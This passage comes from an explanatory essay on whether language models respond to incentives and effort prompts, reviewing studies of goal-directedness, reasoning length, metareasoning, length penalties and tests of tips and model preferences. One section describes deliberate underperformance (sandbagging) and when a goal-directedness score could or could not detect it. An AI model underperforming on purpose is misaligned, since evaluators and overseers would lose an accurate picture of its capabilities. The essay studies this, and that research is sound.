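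On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's moves that were not the best on the real map were the best on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of its failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The true share of such failures may be lower, because some matches would happen by chance when there are only four possible moves and two of them are often equally good. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every mistake as a lack of effort, since a model with an inaccurate picture of the grid may be trying as hard as it can.

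Some of the model's other mistakes had a different cause. In one version of the map, the researchers included a key but no door for it to unlock. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were toward it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it was pursuing the wrong goal, and telling it to do its best might not have helped.

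### A preference for short work

Developers may also have trained the models to keep their outputs short and finish tasks quickly. Measuring each block nine times would then go against that training.

Everitt and colleagues accept that this may be happening, but say it doesn't make their measure less useful. People and animals also balance an immediate goal against background goals, such as saving energy, and we can still ask how much they do for the immediate one. The measure covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model that gives up some accuracy to be brief will score lower, whatever the reason.

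This seems right as a defence of the measurement, but it leaves open whether the shortfall is a lack of effort, because two different causes could produce the same score. A trained preference for brevity could act like the cost of effort in the economists' model, in which case a larger reward should lead the language model to take more measurements. Training could also have given it a fixed habit of measuring each block once or twice, which no reward would change.

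### The same pattern in newer models

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, found a similar shortfall in reasoning models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. For each model, they selected questions that it had answered correctly three times out of three when each was asked alone, then put several of them into one prompt. They measured single-question accuracy in fresh runs, so lucky answers during selection couldn't inflate the drop.

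Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy when a prompt contained ten graduate-level science questions. The questions were independent, so the model didn't have to combine its answers. It wasn't short of space either, since most responses across the models used less than a quarter of the available length.

In the openly available models, the researchers could also see how much reasoning each question received. It shrank roughly according to a power law,

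reasoning per question with k questions ≈ kᵐ × reasoning for the same question alone,

where the exponent m had a median of −0.54 across models and sets of questions. With ten questions, that comes to 10^−0.54 ≈ 0.29, so each question got about 29 per cent of the reasoning it would have had on its own. All the questions lost about the same share, but those that normally needed long traces suffered most. The short ones seem to have had reasoning to spare.

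This result shows how this view differs from equating effort with the amount of reasoning. If each of ten questions gets 29 per cent of the reasoning it would get alone, the ten together get about 2.9 times as much as one question alone. The model therefore made more effort on the longer prompt if effort is the amount of reasoning, but less effort on each question if effort is the share of ability used, because it got some wrong that it could have answered correctly.

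Li and colleagues don't know why the reasoning shrinks. They compared three training stages of OLMo 3 7B and found that the reasoning shrank at a similar rate in all of them. The shrinking therefore didn't begin with the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, though that stage did reduce the damage to accuracy. An earlier stage could still have taught the model to be brief.

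Agents that search the web can also leave resources unused. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling (2025)*, a standard agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro never got above 30.7 per cent on a search test, even when its budget allowed far more searches and page visits than it made. A budget-aware agent built on the same model reached 37.4 per cent with the largest budget, so the model was capable of more than the standard agent achieved. But the budget-aware agent also had a component for verifying its answers, so we can't attribute the whole gain to greater use of the budget.

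### Abilities held back on purpose

A model can also underperform deliberately, for example when a prompt tells it to get questions wrong, and then answer the same questions correctly once that instruction is removed. Its weights are the same in both cases, so it must still have had the ability while it was giving wrong answers. This shows that a model can have ability it isn't using, but not that models ordinarily do, or that promising a tip would make them use it.

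Deliberate underperformance also shows that the formula doesn't measure how much of a model's ability is at work. Suppose a model can get 80 per cent on a test with four options per question, where guessing gives 25 per cent, but it deliberately gets only 5 per cent. Its goal-directedness is

(5 − 25) ÷ (80 − 25) ≈ −0.36.

To be wrong so often, the model has to recognise most of the right answers and avoid them. It uses its knowledge thoroughly, but against the goal of answering correctly. If the goal were to give wrong answers, the same performance would earn a high score.

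So the score depends on which goal we measure against, and the right choice isn't always obvious. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that for this and other reasons goal-directedness can't be an objective measure. They credit Everitt and colleagues with trying to separate how willing an agent is from how capable it is, but that separation doesn't settle what the goal was. A tennis player might want to win, or to win in under an hour. Similarly, Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly if its goal was the most equal pair of towers, but perhaps quite well if its goal was a reasonable pair with little work. This is less of a problem for a user who offers a tip, because she knows which goal she cares about.

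*GDM paper* suggests that an unexpectedly low score could be a warning that a model is underperforming on purpose. That would work only if the model held back more on the whole task than on its parts, because Everitt and colleagues estimate capability from the parts. They have to assume that small tasks take less goal-directedness than large ones. If a model measured carelessly even when measuring was its only job, the estimate of what it could achieve would be too low and the score too high. In our example, if careful measurement would allow towers of 17.5 cm instead of 17.3, the score should be 1.6 ÷ 2.5 = 0.64, not 0.70. A model that was equally careless on the parts and the whole task could get a perfect score.

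### More from the same computation

The fixed-compute argument doesn't count against this sense of effort, because the formula contains no term for computation. A dense model can use more of its ability by taking more measurements, which requires more tokens and more total computation. It can also do so by choosing the same number of measurements more carefully. If it can take ten measurements, it will usually learn more by comparing the second- and third-tallest blocks again than by remeasuring one that is clearly the shortest. The better choice leads to taller towers, with the same number of operations per token.

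But the same is true of a change in which answers are likely. In the earlier example of careful and casual answers, a user's appeal raised the model's accuracy from 62 to 71 per cent, and the most it could reach was 80. If guessing would get 25 per cent, its goal-directedness rose from

(62 − 25) ÷ (80 − 25) ≈ 0.67 to (71 − 25) ÷ (80 − 25) ≈ 0.84.

The model performed closer to its best, so on this view it tried harder. But the appeal may only have cued a more careful kind of writing. The formula would give the same result if the model had instead weighed what a correct answer was worth.

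We can therefore say that a model used more of its ability without claiming that it did more computation or wanted anything. An incentive can improve performance without changing the model's capability only if there is a shortfall of this kind. If a model already scores 1 on a task, offering it a tip, however large, cannot raise its score.

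## Does the model itself decide how much to think?

A prompt can change which answers are likely, how much a model reasons and how much of its ability it uses. The views described so far are compatible with all of this, but they differ on why a model writes 300 tokens of reasoning for one question and 3,000 for another. The model might continue because more reasoning is likely to improve the answer, which would be goal-directed allocation. Or the length might result from patterns learned in training and settings its developer chose.

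Unless a program cuts off the reasoning, the model decides how much to think in a weak sense, because its own computation determines when the reasoning is likely to end. But this is also true of a model that has learned to write about 1,000 tokens whatever the question, so we need a standard for what counts as a deliberate choice.

### When another step is worth taking

The standard comes from rational metareasoning, a theory of how an agent should choose what to think about and for how long. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it in 1991 for artificial intelligence, and psychologists later applied it to people. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give its central quantity, the value of computation:

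VOC(c, b) = E[maxₐ E(U(a) | b′)] − maxₐ E(U(a) | b) − cost(c)

Here c is a possible step of thinking, b is what the agent believes now, and b′ is what it will believe after the step. U(a) is how good it would be to give answer a. The first term is the expected value of the best answer after the step, and the second is the value of the best answer now. The agent should take the step with the highest VOC, and stop thinking when no step has a positive VOC.

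Suppose a right answer is worth $1, and a student thinks option A has a 60 per cent chance of being right and option B has 40. She could do a check that is equally likely to raise A to 90 per cent or lower it to 30. If A fell to 30, she would switch to B, which would then be at 70. The check would therefore raise her chance of being right from 60 per cent to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 80 per cent, so it is worth 20 cents, minus whatever it costs. A weaker check might only move A to 65 or 55 per cent. It would change her confidence, but it is worth nothing because she would answer A either way.

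We can apply the same rule to a reasoning trace. Suppose a model writes in blocks of 500 tokens, each block costs 4 cents, and the model's chance of being right rises as the second column shows.

| Blocks written | Chance of being right | Net value of the next block, answer worth $1 | Net value of the next block, answer worth $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +11 cents | +26 cents |
| 1 | 65% | +5 cents | +14 cents |
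| 2 | 74% | +1 cent | +6 cents |
| 3 | 79% | **−1 cent** | +2 cents |
| 4 | 82% | −3 cents | **−2 cents** |

The fifth block would bring the chance to 83 per cent. A rational allocator stops after three blocks if the answer is worth $1, and after four if it is worth $2. If each block cost 10 cents, it would stop after one block for the $1 answer.

This is the reward-minus-cost model from economics, applied one step at a time. It implies that a language model should think longest about questions where reasoning changes the outcome, which are not necessarily the hardest ones. If the language model is already 99 per cent sure of a sum, the most it could gain from more reasoning is 1 cent, so it should answer at once. It should also answer at once if its chance of being right is 5 per cent and would stay there however long it reasoned.

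*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) points out that an agent that looks only one step ahead can stop too soon. If the first two blocks each add 1 percentage point and the third adds 40, the first block looks like a loss of 3 cents, but all three together gain 42 cents and cost 12. *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore defines the value of a step as the gain from taking it and then continuing optimally. This definition is more accurate, but it requires the agent to predict much more.

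### How training puts a price on tokens

The developer and the user pay for a model's tokens, so the model has a reason to use fewer only if its training gave it one.

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model answers many questions, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the score depends only on whether the answer is right, the model isn't penalized for using more tokens. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that under such a reward no finite expected stopping time is optimal. In the table, when the penalty per block is zero, every block that adds anything is worth writing. In practice, models do stop, because extra reasoning can make answers worse and developers cap the length of traces in training.

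A length penalty changes this by subtracting something from the score for each token. De Sabbata and colleagues used

reward = [log p(right answer | question, trace) − log p(right answer | question)] − γ × (tokens in the trace)

The part in brackets measures how much the trace helped, and γ is the penalty per token. Suppose γ is 0.01 and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 without reasoning. A 100-token trace that raises this to 0.9 scores 1.50 − 1.00 = 0.50. A 200-token trace that raises it to 0.95 helps slightly more but scores much lower, at 1.56 − 2.00 = −0.44.

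Researchers had two Llama models write four reasoning traces for each question, trained the models on the traces with above-average rewards, and repeated the process. The larger model then averaged 146 tokens per question, compared with 215 after similar training that selected traces only for correct answers, and was at least as accurate. The models cut a larger share of their tokens on questions they could already answer without reasoning, so they had not just learned to be brief everywhere.

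This is rational allocation in a sense, but γ appears only in the calculation that ranks traces during training. When the trained model answers a question, the procedure doesn't give it γ or have it weigh γ against the gain from a longer trace. Its weights make short traces likely for some kinds of question and long ones likely for others. Similarly, someone who learned to accelerate gently because petrol was expensive may still do so out of habit in a company car with free fuel, without considering the price.

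As with the preference for short work, we could tell the two apart by raising the reward. If a user made the answer in our table worth $2 instead of $1, a model that weighs costs and gains should go on to a fourth block, while one with a fixed habit should still stop after three.

### How well models stop

Several studies suggest that models often keep reasoning well after it has stopped helping. If they weighed the benefit of more reasoning against the computation it takes, we might expect them to stop sooner.

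Zhai and colleagues took correct traces from four reasoning models, cut each one after every step, and made the model answer at each cut. They counted all the steps after the first right answer as redundant. If a 20-step trace first yields the right answer after step 4, 80 per cent of it is redundant. The average redundant share ranged from 61 to 93 per cent across the models and two sets of mathematics questions. It fell on harder competition problems, but was still between 46 and 85 per cent on the hardest.

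These figures overstate the waste, because the researchers had the right answers and the model did not. An early right answer may have been a guess, and a check that could have changed it may have been worth doing even though the answer stayed the same. *ThinkBrake* (2025) reports a similar comparison for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model. Stopping each trace at the best point in hindsight would have cut its errors on mathematics from about 14 to 6 per cent and its reasoning tokens by 54 per cent. No real allocator could do this well, because finding those points requires knowing in advance which answers are right.

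In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using only the model's own probabilities. Their program developed several traces at once and kept the four with the highest average probability per token. It stopped when the end-of-reasoning marker appeared among the likely next tokens. On 100 competition problems, a model with 7 billion parameters got 92 per cent right with outputs of about 2,600 tokens, compared with 84 per cent and about 3,400 tokens under ordinary sampling.

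Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models implicitly know when to stop, but that ordinary sampling hides this. Their result does show that the model's probabilities contain information about which short traces are good. But the search program compared the traces and acted on the comparison. A model that generates one trace in the usual way has this information in some form but makes little use of it, so the finding is stronger evidence that the model has an ability to stop at the right time than that it exercises that ability.

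### Predicting length from the question

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for signs that the length of a model's reasoning is set before the reasoning begins. They gave open reasoning models competition mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty and recorded each model's activations, the intermediate results inside its layers, just before the first token of reasoning. They then fitted a linear formula to predict the length of the reasoning from these activations. On problems not used in the fitting, the predicted and actual lengths correlated at 0.84 for one model and above 0.8 for models of several sizes.

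They also averaged the activations for each difficulty level and subtracted the average for the easiest level from each of the others. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction and were longer for harder problems. So the model's internal state shifts along roughly one line as difficulty rises.

They tested whether the shift affects length by adding a small multiple of the average vector to the activations, or subtracting it, a technique called steering. Subtracting the vector shortened the reasoning traces and generally lowered accuracy, but didn't change the length of the final answer. Adding it lengthened the traces, and a moderate amount sometimes improved accuracy. One 7-billion-parameter model improved from 50.4 to 55.0 per cent on a set of competition problems, though the average gain over three sets was about 2 points. Steering seems to work mainly by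 changing the probability of the marker that ends the reasoning, which fell when they added the vector and rose when they subtracted it.

Sheng and colleagues describe this as planning. The steering results support part of that description, because they show that something the model computes from the question influences how long it will reason. This counts against the idea that length depends only on how the text happens to unfold.

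But a prediction made from the question is not necessarily a plan. We could predict from a patient's symptoms how long she will stay in hospital without anyone having planned it. The researchers built their vector from the difference between hard and easy problems, so it may represent little more than how hard a problem looks, together with a learned tendency to write more when it looks hard. A rational allocator would also need to estimate how much reasoning would help and how much computation it would take, and the experiment included neither quantity. When the researchers used the vector to shorten traces on easy questions, accuracy held up, so the models had been writing more than those questions needed.

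The study used a simple linear formula, tested mostly Qwen models, and didn't vary the reward. If promising a larger reward moved the activations for the same question along the same direction, the signal would depend on more than difficulty.

### The effect of the first word

*Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that a plan made before the first token often doesn't survive a change in that token, even when the new word means much the same. The researchers studied three models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Nearly all of their traces began with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". Those that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer, and the difference remained when the researchers chose the first word themselves for the same questions.

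The first word might work by leading to different sentences, which then lead to more or less reasoning. To check this, Liu and colleagues took existing traces, replaced only the first token, kept the next 199 tokens unchanged, and let the model continue.

| Model and questions | New first word | Remaining reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, school arithmetic | "To", for a long opening | 1,461 → 419 | 88.6% → 86.3% |
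| Qwen-7B, school arithmetic | "First", for a long opening | 1,019 → 347 | 94.8% → 94.5% |
| Qwen-7B, competition problems | "Okay", for a short opening | 240 → 1,104 | 71.3% → 79.9% |
| Llama-8B, competition problems | "Okay", for a short opening | 278 → 1,992 | 53.4% → 66.8% |

The effect was smaller on programming tasks, where a short opening reduced the remaining reasoning by only 5 to 13 per cent. Much of the effect came from the model attending to the first token at later points in the trace. When the researchers blocked this attention at the points where the first token most affected the next prediction, the gap in length between "First" and "Okay" traces shrank by 51 to 96 per cent.

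This is hard to reconcile with an allocator that weighs each step. The question, the compute per token, and 199 of the first 200 reasoning tokens were the same. However we weigh compute against accuracy, a sensible estimate of the gain from more reasoning shouldn't depend on whether the trace began with "First" or "Okay". The last row is especially strong evidence, because the model was stopping early on problems where more reasoning would have raised its accuracy by 13 points.

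Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate certain expressions with long or short texts. If "Okay" usually came before long traces in the training data, the word would make long continuations more likely without specifying how long the model should reason.

The opening word could still be how the model carries out its plan, if harder questions make "Okay" more likely. That would fit Sheng and colleagues' findings, since the signal they measured comes before the opening word. But the plan would be a loose one, because the program picks the first word at random from the likely ones. The same question can get "Okay" in one run and "First" in the next, and the model doesn't correct for the difference later. The study covers only three related models, and others may depend less on how they begin.

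### Noticing difficulty and responding to it

Wang separates two things that a long trace could reflect. Difficulty registration means that harder problems get more work, while deliberation allocation is how an agent distributes further work once it has run into difficulty. Trace length correlates with human response times, which is evidence of difficulty registration but not of deliberation allocation, since two students could find the same problems hard and still differ in when they give up.

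To study allocation, Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the visual puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27 per cent longer than their failed ones. In the fastest quarter of failed attempts, people typically made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models' failed attempts, by contrast, had longer traces than their successful ones.

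The ratio of successful to failed attempt length was about half as large for models as for people. On a log scale, this contrast was −0.66 (95 per cent interval −0.81 to −0.50), and e^−0.66 ≈ 0.52. Intuitive questions about physical and social situations gave a similar but weaker contrast of −0.41.

Relational reasoning, where the solver judges whether a conclusion follows from statements about how things are related, was an exception. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer than failed ones in both groups. On the 58 problems that both groups attempted, the groups still differed in the same direction as before. But each model got only five to eight of these problems wrong, which is very little evidence for a pattern.

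One possible reading of the visual puzzles is that people stop when they see no prospect of success, while models keep going regardless. The failed traces fit this reading to some extent, since they contained more phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful traces of the same length.

But a model that persists may still be weighing the benefits of continuing against the drawbacks. An agent decides whether to continue before it knows the outcome, so worthwhile work can still end in failure. The decision also depends on what the agent loses by continuing. A person who spends longer on a puzzle loses time, while a model trained without a length penalty may have learned to act as if extra tokens had no drawback. In our table, an allocator for which tokens have no drawback would continue as long as there was any chance of improvement. It would therefore write its longest traces on the problems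 it never solved, which is what Wang found. So the result shows that models and people stop differently, but not whether models weigh benefits against drawbacks.

The data are also limited because each model attempted each problem only once. The comparison on a given puzzle is therefore between models that solved it and models that didn't, rather than between good and bad runs of one model, so it can't show any single model's stopping rule. Wang proposes giving the same model the same problem many times with randomly assigned token budgets. If accuracy kept rising with the budget, the long failures could be a side effect of a policy that works well on average. If it levelled off while the traces kept growing, the extra reasoning would be mostly wasted.

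### Rewards that lengthen or shorten reasoning

Training experiments can show how penalising token use changes a model. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) first examined when an answer's length affects its accuracy. The paper sampled 64 answers per question from Qwen3 models and grouped the questions by how often the model got them right. On questions with a success rate between 25 and 75 per cent, answers of moderate length were more accurate than much shorter or longer ones. Length made little difference on easier and harder questions.

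That is roughly where computation should be most valuable, although the method produces some of the pattern. In one set of questions, the smallest model answered 84 per cent of those it found easy correctly in all 64 attempts, so length could not be related to accuracy on them. The researchers also measured length relative to the average correct answer, which makes a peak near that average more likely.

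They then trained models with two simple rewards,

short reward = y − L / L_max and long reward = y + L / L_max,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the length of the reasoning, and L_max is the maximum length allowed. With a maximum of 6,144 tokens, a right answer after 1,536 tokens would earn 0.75 under the short reward and 1.25 under the long one.

Both rewards had unintended effects later in training. Under the short reward, Qwen3-4B at first reasoned more briefly without losing accuracy, but its traces then grew again, mainly because wrong answers were getting longer. He and colleagues suspect that continued pressure to be brief damaged the model's ability to complete a solution. The long reward produced longer traces, but late in training the extra text became increasingly repetitive. A model that chose its length to maximise reward would have had no reason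 to write longer wrong answers when length was penalised. Training adjusts weights toward whatever has scored well, and the resulting behaviour can drift away from what the reward was meant to encourage.

Their own method, CARE, chooses the direction separately for each question. The model writes 16 answers, and the training program compares the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight. If the longer ones were right more often, the reward for that question favours length. If the shorter ones did better, it favours brevity, and if there was no difference, only correctness counts. Here are the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems:

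| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 52.7% | 11,078 |
| Reward for correctness only | 54.8% | 7,767 |
| CARE | 57.4% | 6,907 |

Training for correctness alone also shortened the answers by about 30 per cent, so a model can become briefer without a penalty on tokens. CARE shortened them further, by a smaller amount, and improved accuracy again. Its comparison of short and long answers gives a rough estimate of whether more reasoning is worthwhile, but the training program makes the comparison, using 16 finished answers and the correct solution. The trained model has neither when it answers a user's question, so it can only apply what it has learned about similar questions.

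### Learned allocation and weighing during the answer

The strongest claim on the other side comes from *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026). DeepSeek and Qwen models were given puzzles in which two of several variables determined an outcome, and had to find the pair from a list of trials. A model could test each pair against all the trials, or go through the trials and rule out pairs. Three variables make 3 possible pairs, and 16 make 120. As the number of variables grew, the models tended to switch from testing pairs to ruling them out. They switched less, or hardly at all, when the rule linking the variables to the outcome meant that each trial ruled out few pairs.

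Hu and colleagues conclude that "resource rationality", the efficient use of limited thinking, emerges without any explicit reward for saving computation. The switch between methods is sensible, and it tracks each method's usefulness more closely than a rule of "write more when it looks hard" would predict. But the researchers varied only the puzzles, not the value of a right answer or the penalty for each token. A model could have learned from many worked solutions which method people use for each kind of problem, and it would then behave the same way.

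Learned allocation can account for all of these results, including why harder questions get longer traces, why those traces are often too long, and why an opening word can affect their length more than the benefit of continuing does. Weighing during the answer explains the sensible cases equally well, but it needs extra assumptions to explain the others. For example, it can explain persistence if the model gives almost no weight to the number of tokens it uses, but such a model should not have stopped early after "First".

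A model that has learned how to allocate work could still be deciding how much to think. People also learn from experience which problems are worth the effort, and they often act on that knowledge without calculating anything. Their effort is responsive to incentives because it can change when the stakes do, even on a familiar kind of problem. The experimenters in these studies changed the difficulty of the question, the first word, the activations, or the reward used in training. None of them told a trained model that an answer had become more valuable and measured whether it reasoned longer where that would help.

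Training could in principle produce a model that does respond to stated penalties and rewards. De Sabbata and colleagues used the same penalty per token throughout. A developer could instead vary the penalty and the reward for a right answer from question to question, state both in the prompt, and use them to score each trace. To score well, the model would have to use both numbers and some estimate of how much further reasoning would help. It would still learn how to allocate its reasoning during training, but it would weigh the penalty against the likely benefit while answering.

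## What incentives assume about a model, and how the tests came out

A user who promises a language model a tip expects the higher stakes to make it try harder. If trying harder means a shift toward better answers, a longer reasoning trace or fuller use of ability, any words that produce that change are as good as a reward. If it means goal-directed allocation, the promise has to change the model's behavior because of the tip's value.

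### What a reward needs in order to work

In the economists' model, a pupil who values each correct answer at b puts in 2b units of effort, so an envelope that raises b from $1 to $2 raises her effort from 2 units to 4. We can remove one assumption at a time to see what this result depends on.

1. She has ability that she isn't using. If 2 units were the most she could manage on the day, a higher b would leave her at 2.
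2. A cost or a competing aim keeps that ability unused. If effort cost her nothing, she would already have gone to her limit for $1, and the second dollar would have nothing to outweigh.
3. She knows about the outcome, and it matters to her. If the envelope held a currency she could never spend, b would stay at $1.
4. What she expects to gain determines how much she does. If she thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the researchers will let her keep the money, the promise adds 10 cents to b, and she stops at 2.2 units instead of 4.

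A language model could plausibly meet the first two conditions. Everitt and colleagues found that most models left some of their ability unused, and a trained preference for short answers could act as a competing aim. The last two conditions are harder to meet. A promise of $1,000 is part of the model's input, but this doesn't make the money matter to the model.

A prompt can change a model's answers without meeting either of the last two. A sentence about the user's career could make careful answers more common just by cueing a careful kind of writing, and "think hard" can lengthen a trace without offering anything. A tip could improve the model's answers in either of these ways without working as an incentive. So anyone who says a tip motivated a model is claiming goal-directed allocation, even if they saw only a better score or a longer trace.

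An exhortation such as "do your very best" requires much less of a model than an incentive does. It describes the work and attaches no consequence to it, so the model only needs some unused ability and a tendency to follow instructions. Even if we call following instructions a goal, the model doesn't have to weigh that goal against anything for the exhortation to work. Similarly, a soldier may stand up straighter when told to without wanting anything he would gain by it.

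To tell an incentive from a cue, an experimenter should keep the task and surrounding wording the same and change only how much the model values the outcome. Money is a poor choice because a model can't spend it.

### Outcomes that models rank high and low

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a test of this kind on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first measured each model's preferences by making it choose between pairs of outcomes thousands of times. Each outcome was saving a certain number of people of a given religion or nationality, saving a certain number of animals, or enacting a policy. They used the choices to calculate a score for each outcome, called its utility. The larger the gap between two outcomes' utilities, the more likely the model is to choose the one with the higher utility.

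These scores correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices that Zhou and Ackerman had set aside for checking. Saving more members of a group almost always scored higher than saving fewer. Developers presumably never intended some of the preferences, such as ranking people of some nationalities above others. It would be worrying if preferences like these affected how well a model did its work.

The models then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each model wrote one text for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Three other models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, compared the two texts without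 seeing the outcomes. They judged each pair in both orders, and the majority decided.

A null result could also mean that the tasks leave no room for better work, or that the judges can't recognise it. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three more comparisons with the same tasks and judges:

- They added an exhortation to one of two prompts that both promised money for a children's hospital.
- They told the model that it was a "world-class" essayist, translator and so on, or only a "skilled" one.
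- They promised to fund something harmful, or left out the sponsor altogether.

The table gives the share of pairs won by the first-named text, leaving out ties.

| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked against low-ranked outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | **51.2%** |
| Exhortation against none | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | **76.8%** |
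| "World-class" against "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | **61.2%** |
| Harmful cause against no sponsor | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | **40.5%** |

The average was 51.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 48.7 to 53.6, so we can't distinguish it from chance. High-ranked outcomes didn't reliably improve the writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The exhortation reliably improved it in 25 of them, and "world-class" in 10.

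The exhortation also made the texts longer, on average by about 17 words for essays, 14 for grant abstracts and 66 for incident reports. High-ranked outcomes changed the length by less than 5 words on each of these tasks, and harmful causes shortened the texts by 15 to 25 words. The judges tended to prefer longer texts, so length probably explains part of the exhortation's advantage, but it doesn't explain all of it. A separate model rated samples of the texts blind, and after adjusting for length, its ratings were still higher for depth of argument in the exhorted essays and for concrete recommendations in the exhorted incident reports.

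Reasoning was off in these runs, so the exhortation improved the writing without any reasoning trace. This fits better with the view that effort is the share of its ability a model uses than with the view that effort is the amount of reasoning it does.

### Checks on the null result

The high-ranked outcomes might not have been valuable enough. If so, pairs with a larger gap in utility should have favoured the high-ranked side more often, but there was no reliable trend across gaps of 0.31 to 4.23 units. Each extra unit multiplied the high-ranked side's odds of winning by an estimated 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14.

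The high-ranked side won 57.3 per cent of the time among the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps. In *do llms have desires*, a forum post about the study, Ackerman (2026) traces this to the policy outcomes. The models seem to have done worse work for policies they ranked very low, rather than better work for policies they ranked high.

The models might also have needed time to consider what was at stake. Zhou and Ackerman tested this only on the essays, turning reasoning on for all seven models, and high-ranked outcomes still made no difference. They also tried tasks with right and wrong answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the models solved 57.7 per cent of the problems for a high-ranked outcome, 59.5 per cent for a low-ranked one and 57.3 per cent with no incentive.

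The main comparison can't rule out a very small effect. Of its 8,400 pairs, 4,535 ended in a tie and were left out of the average. Counting each tie as half a win for each side lowers the average from 51.2 to about 50.6 per cent. The judges were also language models, so the result covers only differences that such judges can detect. Within those limits, it is good evidence that a model can rank an outcome highly without working harder to bring it about.

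### How much better the exhorted texts were

A win rate of 76.8 per cent is easier to picture if we compare it with what a user gets by asking for several drafts and keeping the best, without urging the model to try harder.

Suppose a model writes n drafts, we pick the best one, and then the model writes one more. All n + 1 drafts come from the same output distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best of them all. The extra draft is the best with probability 1/(n + 1), and otherwise our pick beats it. So

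probability that the best of n beats one further draft = n/(n + 1)

The best of n drafts has a win rate, p, of n/(n + 1), which is 50 per cent for one draft, 67 for two, 75 for three and 80 for four. The exhortation's 76.8 per cent falls between three and four drafts. Solving for n gives p/(1 − p), or 0.768 ÷ 0.232 ≈ 3.3 drafts. The exhortation was equivalent to about 5 drafts for essays alone and about 1.6 for translations. Calling the model "world-class" was also equivalent to about 1.6 drafts on average, and a high-ranked outcome to about 1.05.

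By this measure, the exhortation had a substantial effect but didn't take the models beyond their ordinary abilities. A user could have found equally good texts among a handful of drafts written without it. The result is therefore compatible with the view that prompts only change which answers are likely, but it doesn't prove that view, since the texts written with the exhortation may have been good in different ways from the best ones written without it.

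The comparison assumes that the judges can rank all drafts by quality without mistakes. If they picked the better text only 90 per cent of the time, an observed rate of 76.8 per cent would correspond to a true rate of 83.5 per cent, or about 5 drafts. Ties would lower the estimate. If half the exhortation pairs had been ties and we counted each as half a win, the rate would fall to 63.4 per cent, or about 1.7 drafts. The comparison also assumes that the user would pick the same draft as the judges, and so shares their preference for longer texts. Finally, a win rate measures how often one text was better, not how much better it was.

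### Donations to causes a model prefers

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also found that preferences had little influence on the quality of work. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute measured how five frontier models ranked 72 entities that could receive donations. They then tested in separate sessions whether the rankings predicted what the models did.

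A model's own ranking of the entities strongly predicted its advice when a user asked which of two to donate to, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. Models also declined more often to give advice about entities they ranked low.

Slama and colleagues tested the quality of the models' work with yes-or-no questions about short passages. They told the models that the user was in a competition and would donate the prize money to a named entity if the answers were right. Two of the five models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred. One of these answered 88.9 per cent of questions correctly for its least preferred entities and 89.5 per cent for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427. A third model showed signs of the opposite pattern, and the other two showed no relationship between preference and accuracy.

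On longer tasks, where the models could search the web and run programs, none did reliably better for a preferred entity. Slama and colleagues warn that they ran too few trials to detect a small effect. They also kept reasoning to a minimum in all the tests, so a model had little chance to reason about the donation before it answered.

The contrast between advice and accuracy isn't very surprising. Advising a user to donate to one entity over another is almost the same choice as saying which one the model prefers, so a model can give consistent answers to both without caring about either entity. To answer a question more accurately for the sake of a donation, the model would have to change how it works on an unrelated task. Nahum and colleagues found a similar split. Models were more likely to choose a task with a $1,000 reward, but the promise didn't generally improve their work.

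### Tips, threats and bonuses

Users promise money more often than donations. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested popular prompts that use money, threats or appeals on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and two Gemini models. They asked the science questions in GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, each 25 times with each prompt. Depending on the prompt, the user offered a tip of $1,000 or a trillion dollars, threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy, or said that the answer mattered to their career.

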